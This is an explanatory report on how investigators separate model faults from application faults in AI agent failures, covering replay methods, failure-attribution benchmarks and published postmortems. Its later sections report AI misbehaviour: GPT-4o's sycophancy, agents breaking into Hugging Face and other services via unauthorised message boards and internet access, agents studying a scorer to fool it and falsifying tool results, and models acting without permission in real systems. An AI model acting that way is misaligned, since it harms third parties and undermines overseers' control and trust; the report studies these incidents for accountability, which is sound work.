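After swapping single layers, investigators can swap pairs. Eight layers allow eight single swaps and 28 pairs. Including the unchanged system, that makes 37 versions to test, or 37,000 runs at 1,000 runs per version. Investigators would normally start with the layers that changed shortly before the failure. If a system has failed since its first day, there is no working version to restore. Investigators can still try another model or another application, but the result shows only that one is worse than the other.

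### Two changes that fail together

Suppose the company replaces its model and its application in the same week, and wrong payments jump. The new model leaves the currency out of a payment order if the invoice mentions it only once, whereas the old model always stated it. When an order has no currency, the new application assumes US dollars instead of rejecting the order as the old one did. Investigators replay 1,000 invoices with all four combinations of old and new model and application, and count the wrong payments in each.

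| | Old application | New application |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 3% |
| New model | 2% | 18% |

On its own, the new model adds 1 point to the failure rate and the new application adds 2. If these effects simply added up, the two together would fail on 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 per cent of invoices. They fail on 18 per cent, and the remaining 14 points are the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present:

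18 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 14.

Swapping one layer at a time would have misled the investigators. Adding either the new model or the new application to the old system would have seemed to cause little problem. In the failing system, restoring the old model would have removed 15 points of the 17-point rise, and restoring the old application would have removed 16. Each team could then have shown that the other's change caused nearly the whole rise.

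A Shapley split, a method from game theory, divides the rise between the two changes by averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which they could have happened. The new model adds 1 point if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 8. The new application adds 2 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 9, so the two shares add up to the full 17-point rise. According to *ReplayRCA*, a method called Causal Agent Replay uses Shapley values to divide credit among interacting steps in an agent's run, but its developer has validated it only on synthetic models.

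The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of replays. If replays are independent, 1,000 per combination give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the interaction. The margin is 9 points with 100 replays and 20 points with 20, at which point investigators couldn't tell whether there was an interaction.

### What the split leaves out

A replay measures what the parts do, not who should have prevented the failure. That depends on what each company knew, what it had promised and what it could reasonably have checked. Suppose the provider announced six weeks earlier that the new model might omit the currency, and nobody at the company read the notice. Most people would blame the company more in that case, and the provider more if it had said nothing. The replays would split 8 and 9 either way.

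The shares also depend on how investigators divide the system into parts. Suppose a failure occurs only when the new model, new instructions and a new tool are all present. The model's share is a half if the instructions and the tool count together as one application, but a third if they count separately.

The split between model and application also doesn't determine what to repair. Restoring the rule that rejects orders without a currency might take an hour and cut failures to about 2 per cent. Retraining the model would take far longer, and the failure rate with the new application would still be about 3 per cent.

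### Interactions in working systems

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant test, which combined four models with four harnesses. A harness is the program that prepares a model's input, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. The analysis covers six sets of tasks and 52,168 runs, including some reference systems. The following shares of tasks solved come from 45 software repairs and a set of long planning tasks.

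| Model | Harness | Software repairs | Long planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | OpenCode | 62.8% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | Codex CLI | 30.6% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | OpenCode | 32.2% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | Codex CLI | 36.1% | 50.7% |

On software repairs, MiniMax scored 32 points lower with Codex CLI than with OpenCode, while DeepSeek scored 4 points higher. MiniMax was therefore much stronger than DeepSeek with OpenCode but weaker with Codex CLI. On the planning tasks, MiniMax scored 66 points higher with Codex CLI than with OpenCode. So even a finding that a model and a harness work badly together applies only to the kind of task tested.

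Zhang and colleagues measure interactions relative to the average of each model and each harness, whereas the payment example uses the old version as the baseline. The payment agent's 14-point interaction would be 3.5 points on their scale. Investigators comparing figures from different reports need to check which scale each uses.

In one of their cases, a suspicious pattern turned out not to be the cause. On a set of office tasks lasting several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 scored about 70 out of 100 with OpenCode but only 12 with Codex CLI or Pi CLI. In 40 per cent of the Pi CLI runs, but none of the OpenCode runs, the model's reasoning stated an intended action and no action followed. These missing actions don't explain the low scores, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others with the same harness. Nearly all the low-scoring runs ended normally, with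 no error to alert anyone.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found that changing the model affected pass rates more than changing the harness. With the harness fixed, changing the model moved the pass rate by up to 16.8 points, from 4.3 to 21.1 per cent. With the model fixed, changing the harness moved it by only 4.9 points in one comparison and 7.2 in another. These spreads depend on what the researchers chose to compare, and their models ranged from weak to strong on these tasks. An operator that has moved to a slightly newer version of the same model can't conclude from these results that the model is the more likely cause of a fault.

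The kinds of failure can also change while the failure rate stays the same. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that a new harness often changed which kinds of failure occurred, in ways that differed for each model. Investigators should therefore count each kind of failure separately in every replay.

### Why a replay may not repeat the failure

Random sampling is one reason a replay may differ from the original run. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always chooses the most probable word, but the output often still varies.

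Rounding is part of the reason a model's results can differ from one run to the next. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.008 and the total rounds to 1.01. Models do billions of such additions, with more digits, and the order can change between runs.

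*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order of the additions. The payment agent's output can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the server at 13:59, and the company's logs will not include that number.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two words are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation negligibly affected probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. The amount of variation also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that word probabilities varied roughly five to eleven times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit format,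 as in FP16, another 16-bit format.

These differences are more likely to appear in long runs. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of coming out differently, 63 per cent of replays of a 200-step run will depart from the original somewhere. After that point the agent may open different files and call different tools. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes special software that makes outputs identical to the last bit, but it has drawbacks, and an operator can't install it on a provider's servers. The operator has to compare failure rates over many runs instead of expecting a single replay to match the original.

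A provider may also change how it runs a model between the incident and the replay, without announcing the change or renaming the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that identical open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have performed differently at different hosting companies. Differences in serving software or weight compression could explain this.

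Investigators can detect such a change by repeating a combination whose failure rate they already know. If the old model with the old application failed on 1 per cent of invoices in March and fails on 4 per cent now, something outside the experiment has changed. They should also run all four combinations over the same days in mixed order. Otherwise an update on Wednesday might affect only the combinations they ran last, and they might mistake its effects for a fault in the new application.

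### What each company can't see

Neither the operator nor the provider can do the whole investigation alone, because the operator usually has no access to the model's weights or the servers, and the provider has no access to the application's logs.

The operator can help the provider by taking the exact input from the log and sending it straight to the model several hundred times, without the application. If the model writes the wrong account number in 15 per cent of replies, the provider can repeat the test without knowing anything about payments. The provider can then run the same input on an earlier model and on different servers to separate a fault in the weights from one in the serving infrastructure.

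If the model never makes the mistake on its own, the cause may be in the application, or the copied input may be incomplete. Removing personal data before sharing the case can also remove the cause. A model that swaps digits in a 22-digit account number may handle a row of Xs correctly, so a made-up number of the same length is a better substitute. The operator should check that the altered case still fails before sending it.

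### The first error and the decisive one

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Suppose the payment agent misreads an invoice's date at step 2, which affects nothing. At step 5 it takes the account number from the outdated list. At step 7 a second agent, which is supposed to check the number against the supplier register, approves the payment without doing so. At step 8 the money goes out.

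The first error is at step 2. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps adjust correctly. If a run has more than one, they choose the earliest. Correcting the date at step 2 would not have saved the payment, so the decisive error is at step 5.

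Chen and colleagues would choose step 7 because they look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. They treat an error as recoverable as long as a later part of the system is explicitly meant to catch it. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first leads investigators to repair the list, and the second leads them to repair the check. A report that names "the" failing step should therefore state which definition it uses.

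Neither definition picks the step that looks worst. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can show stronger signs of failure because they inherit an earlier mistake. Here the payment at step 8 is the most obvious failure in the log, but the dispatch program worked as intended.

### How well automated attribution works

An agent's log can be too long for staff to study after every failure, so researchers have tried to automate the analysis. The 2025 study tested automated analysis on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a combined 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers, which they settled by discussion.

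The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5 per cent correct. It was best at naming the faulty step when it went step by step, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing, averaged the same way. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. They did better on totals, and correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often.

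Cemri and colleagues studied types of failure instead of single steps. With six expert annotators, they examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* states that the types came from 150 runs. A language model later applied them to 1,642 runs.

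Redesigning parts of these systems without changing the model improved results by 9.4 per cent in one case and 15.6 per cent in another. So some failures that look like a model's limitations can be fixed by changing the application. The experiments don't show how much a better model would have helped.

The 14 types also leave out many failures that happen outside the laboratory. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared the types with failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63 per cent of the reported failures matched none of them. In a closer look at 50 cases, the figure was 78 per cent.

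By October 2026 the best results on the Who&When cases had improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, then traces how suspicious steps affected later ones. In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, but another overlooked a film in it at step 16, so the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

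| Method | Test cases | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 2025 methods, on GPT-4o | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| All at once, on a 2026 model | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA, on the same 2026 model | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| All at once, on the same 2026 model | Who&When Pro | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA, on the same 2026 model | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The first row averages over two kinds of system and two test conditions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports almost the same best figures as DeFA, 72.3 and 50.0 per cent. Failures are still harder to trace in hand-built systems, which tend to have longer logs. *FALAT* (2026) found the right step in 46 per cent of cases from automatically generated systems but only 29 per cent from hand-built ones.

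The 80.3 per cent probably overstates accuracy on real failures. Who&When Pro replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted one error, so the correct answer is reliably known but the error is easier to find. The simplest method, reading the log all at once, rises from 17.9 to 69.7 per cent without being improved. Deng and colleagues tested 300 of these cases, and only 89 counted towards the score for naming the agent. Real failures usually don't come with a single inserted error, so 52.7 per cent is the better guide. Allowing a margin of three steps raises it to 71.7 per cent, which is good enough to show an investigator where to start.

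People don't always agree either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators all chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 96 per cent. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different AI judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical information. Some of this disagreement arises because some runs contain more than one important error, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several in each case.

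Letting the automated investigator rerun the system has helped only a little so far. In tests by Chen and colleagues, replays raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Those replays mostly changed single steps, so they provide little evidence about how well swapping whole layers would work.

None of these scores measures how well a method separates model faults from application faults. In all but one of the 127 Who&When systems, every agent ran on the same model, so naming the agent that failed identifies a role, with its own instructions and tools, rather than a model. Investigators still have to compare the inputs and outputs of the failed step, and perhaps replay it, before they know whether to contact the model provider.

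### When permissions should have contained the error

Suppose the model receives a correct invoice and a correct list of bank details. It still orders a change to the supplier's account number, which nobody requested, and then pays the new account. The agent needed permission to make payments but had no need to edit the list.

Many engineers would call this an application fault. Models are known to make mistakes sometimes, the operator decided what the agent could do, and a narrower permission would have made the mistake harmless. The principle that Chen and colleagues use supports the same conclusion, since under it the fault lies with the part whose job was to catch the error.

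One objection is that this reasoning would make every harmful model error an application fault, because an operator could contain any error by giving the agent no permissions. Providers would then have less reason to reduce errors, and operators would not learn which models make more of them. The missing restriction also doesn't change what the model did. In a replay, either a better model or a narrower permission would have prevented the loss, so the explanation should include both the model's error and the missing restriction.

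The claim therefore depends on the words "should have". They are justified if the permission was unreasonable given what the operator knew beforehand, as it was for an agent that could edit a register it only needed to read. They are harder to justify if the operator set a sensible limit for a model that made one mistake in 1,000 orders, and an unannounced update then raised the rate to 20 in 1,000. Permissions also cannot stop some errors. If the model pays a genuine supplier the usual amount for an invoice that another supplier sent, the payment looks like any other, and only checking each payment against its invoice would contain the error.

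For the edited register, investigators can record both that the model made a change nobody asked for and that the application allowed it. The operator can and should remove the permission the same afternoon, however much of the blame it accepts. The provider still needs to know about the model's unrequested change, because the same model may be running in other applications that grant the same permission. Who pays for the loss is a legal question, and a court may weigh the two findings differently from an engineer.

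## What have published investigations found?

The payment example specifies the cause of the failure. Investigators of real failures have had to start from users' complaints, an alarm or another company's disclosure, and have taken from a day to many months to name a cause.

### Three serving faults that looked like a worse model

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the serving infrastructure, not in what the models had learned.

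The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31.

About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many users. If 1 per cent of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 has a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once. The actual errors were less evenly spread, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and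 stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. A customer who sent the same requests to the same model on both services might have found a clue to the problem.

The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third problem went back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that on one type of chip the software that chooses each next word sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. For eight months the workaround had also been hiding another bug, in the compiler that translates code for the chip. That bug produced completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model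 configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on September 12 that the company had found the root causes. The evidence is strongest for the compiler bug, which engineers reduced to a short program that gave wrong results on the chip and correct ones on an ordinary processor. They sent this program to the compiler's developers, who could run it themselves. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change as a precaution, so the cause is only suspected for that model.

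Anthropic's usual tests did not detect these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one and promised to run quality tests continuously on live servers.

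### Three changes in the program around the model

Users complained again in spring 2026, and this time the fault was in the application. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. Customers who sent requests directly to the models were unaffected, which is good evidence against a fault in the weights or the servers.

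In one deliberate change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users preferred the better answers that came with longer reasoning, and the company restored the old default on April 7. Whether the change counts as a fault depends on what the default was meant to achieve.

Another change, on March 26, was meant to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug discarded it again at every later turn. The model went on editing files without any record of why it had made its previous edits, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. The bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find and confirm it.

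The last was an instruction, added on April 16, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop with the instruction in place, for both models they tried. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions and to have more of its staff use the version that customers get.

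Fortune (2026) quoted users who felt the company had denied the problem for weeks. One of them appreciated the postmortem but doubted that it covered everything. Users can tell whether the answers have improved, but they can't rerun the tests used to identify the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, changed the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

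OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. The fault was in the model, but that night they changed its standing instructions, which are part of the application. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several scores for each answer, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together reduced the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

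OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The rollback showed that the fault came with the update, but it removed every change at once, so it couldn't show which of them contributed to it. OpenAI published no results from retraining the model with some of the changes left out.

The account gives more detail about why nobody stopped the release. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

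The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. People often like agreeable answers, so a trial that measures whether they like the answers misses the same fault as a training score built from the same reactions. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was independent of that score.

OpenAI had published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days earlier. It described desirable qualities that had unintended side effects, and OpenAI promised to refine the model's training and instructions. The second account added the new score and the testers' doubts. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

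### Two explanations from xAI

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, blamed the application for both of Grok's best-known failures of 2025. On May 14, Grok's account on the social network X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed the bot's instructions at about 3:15 that morning without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock.

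On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies that afternoon. On July 12, the company explained that a code update late on July 7 had brought retired instructions back into use for 16 hours, much as Knight Capital's update had revived old trading code. The bot was instructed not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI's engineers found the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions, and the company removed the old code. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model.

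Outsiders could check only parts of this. xAI had published Grok's instructions, as it promised in May, and outsiders noticed a recent line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on July 8. But the July 12 explanation quoted different lines, which the code update had added, so outsiders could not tell from the published instructions alone what the model had received.

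The historian Angus Johnston also pointed out that one widely shared antisemitic reply came in a conversation where nobody had posted anything bigoted before it. An instruction to match the tone of other posts doesn't explain that reply.

xAI also did not report giving other models the same instructions and posts, so its explanation doesn't rule out that the combination of Grok's model and its instructions caused the behavior. Outsiders had even less to examine in the May case because they had no access to the records of who changed the instructions and how.

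### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented failure that involved several layers at once. Hugging Face detected it first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that staff did so largely with their own AI tools, and identifies the attacker only as an autonomous system of AI agents.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test their skill at cyber-attacks. The technical report OpenAI published on August 26 shows how many chances the company had to find the problem earlier.

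| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alarm leads staff to an ExploitGym run; those on call advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that someone has gained administrator access to an internal software store, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cyber-attack tests resume |
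| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alarm at OpenAI leads to the ExploitGym tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Because the two companies found these details separately, the match is strong evidence that they were investigating the same event. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes the irony that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke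 credentials.

The link came seven days after the intrusion ended and 23 days after the June alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of handling incidents didn't realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

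Stopping the agents also took longer than it first appeared. By July 23, staff had reported that every task using the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too.

### How the first account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21, a day after establishing the link, and revised it three times. It first attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company said the second model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. In the same update, it disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services during the incident.

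The July 21 account credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate for the July 19 alarm, but readers learned only in August about the earlier alarms and the decision not to stop the run in June.

OpenAI's first account also described the agents as trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, found instead that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not deter the agents, because they were studying the scorer.

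### What OpenAI blamed on the models and on the test

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It considers some of these faults in the models and others faults in the test.

OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward. In one run used to train the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to access. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common throughout that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to channels they hadn't been given.

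The test environment gave the agents a reason to look for workarounds. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Part of this difference may arise because agents spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that longer runs made an agent more likely to join the board.

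Nobody knows exactly how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators of 30 to 40 per cent, which would be at least 269 tasks. Either models "solved" about 70 impossible tasks by an unintended route, or the estimate is too high.

OpenAI's best evidence about the application's effect comes from rerunning its tests, which had left out the instructions and safeguards that its customers' products use. When it gave agents the instructions and harness from its products, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99% in some preliminary tests. This shows that the instructions and harness had a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the models. The tests used the same benchmark, and a model that stays within bounds only when its instructions encourage it to may fail again where those instructions are missing.

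OpenAI also found faults in its own organisation. It plans to settle in advance which teams must respond and who may pause an activity. It is building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, and has narrowed the network access of its research systems. The company calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect the next one.

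The description of the event as a rare combination is harder to accept. July's intrusion was on a new scale, but the same report records similar behaviour (improvised message boards and attempts to reach the internet) in several unrelated training runs from May onwards.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the models' reasoning text. They estimate the records cover a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board in the period they studied. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

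The team's first set of about 285 records was much narrower because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied a broader set for the last visit. METR reports that the later visits significantly expanded and revised the findings.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. METR explains that the period formally began on June 26, but the investigators saw only one record from before July 6. The inquiry did not cover the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, the planned repairs or how the behaviour arose in training. No outsider has therefore confirmed OpenAI's central claim about the models, that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. The investigators also could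 not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. METR acknowledges that these agents made errors that the team didn't notice for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were analysing, and might have misled the team deliberately, though nobody saw them do so. The team checked samples by hand. A different company's model would have been a better choice, at least for a second opinion.

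More than 7 per cent of the records contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified, and all of these falsifications were small, obvious trials. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both statements could be true, because a log can accurately record a false tool result.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

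OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, nine days after the disclosure. According to *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that was conducting its own investigation.

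Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left the environment connected to the internet when it should have been sealed off, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, didn't have to break out. The misconfiguration explains how they reached real systems, but not what they did there. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that their targets were real. This suggests that the model matters too, though six runs are too few to measure how much.

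An incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic, the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was intentional, fixing misconfigured connections would not have prevented those actions.

Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. In August, while assembling records for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The search had relied on an AI agent and on the company's mistaken belief about which runs could reach the internet.

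### How the NTSB divided the causes of the Uber crash

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, can compel companies to hand over evidence. The companies help with technical questions, but the board writes the findings.

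On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous path each time the classification changed, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed braking by another second.

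The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

After 20 months, the board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

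Much of the report covers the software's errors, but that statement of causes doesn't name them. The board first established what each part did and then judged separately who should have prevented the harm. That separation is a reply to the objection that the statement puts a distracted employee ahead of a design that relied on her constant attention. A similar statement about the Hugging Face intrusion would have to list the June decision to let the run continue alongside the impossible tasks and the models' training.

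### Company and independent investigations compared

Company investigators can work much faster because they already have the logs, the code and the authority to run tests. The table gives the time from the start of the fault or intrusion to the published explanation.

| Failure | Investigator | Days to published cause | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Anthropic | 43 | The compiler bug |
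| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Anthropic | 50 | The reasoning setting, which users can change |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | 8 | The answers, but not the training |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | 1 | Almost nothing |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | 5 | The quoted instructions, but not the code that added them |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | OpenAI; METR and Redwood on some questions | 46 | The agents' conduct, mostly in one week |
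| Uber crash, 2018 | NTSB | 611 | The evidence the board released |

The fastest explanations were also the hardest to verify. They may still be true, because a changed instruction is easier to find than an intermittent bug. An operator that depends on the failed model needs a repair within days and can't wait 20 months for a board to report. It can act on the provider's first account while treating the stated cause as provisional, and ask for a test it can run itself, like the short program that reproduced Anthropic's compiler bug.

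Companies have published findings that embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, reported that it overruled its testers and that its staff did too little in response to an alarm. But companies also decide which questions to investigate, and the published accounts of Grok's failures and the GPT-4o update depend entirely on each company's own description of what its tests showed. METR and Redwood could read the agents' records themselves, and they reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about the agents' motive.

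An invited investigator is not fully independent, however. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free use of its models for the analysis, but paid it nothing else. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

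The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR would want investigators in a fuller inquiry to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would fix the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, with quicker, narrower reports establishing the basic facts first. The NTSB works in a similar order. It could investigate the Uber crash without the company's invitation, and it published its preliminary report after about two months.

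## What does the law require, and who is liable for a shared fault?

The NTSB could investigate the Uber crash without an invitation because a statute gives it that power. To make AI-driven software stoppable, legislators can require a company to build a kill switch, require it to use the switch in stated circumstances, or let a public authority order a stop. A company that only has to build a switch may never use it, and an authority's order achieves little if the company has no switch.

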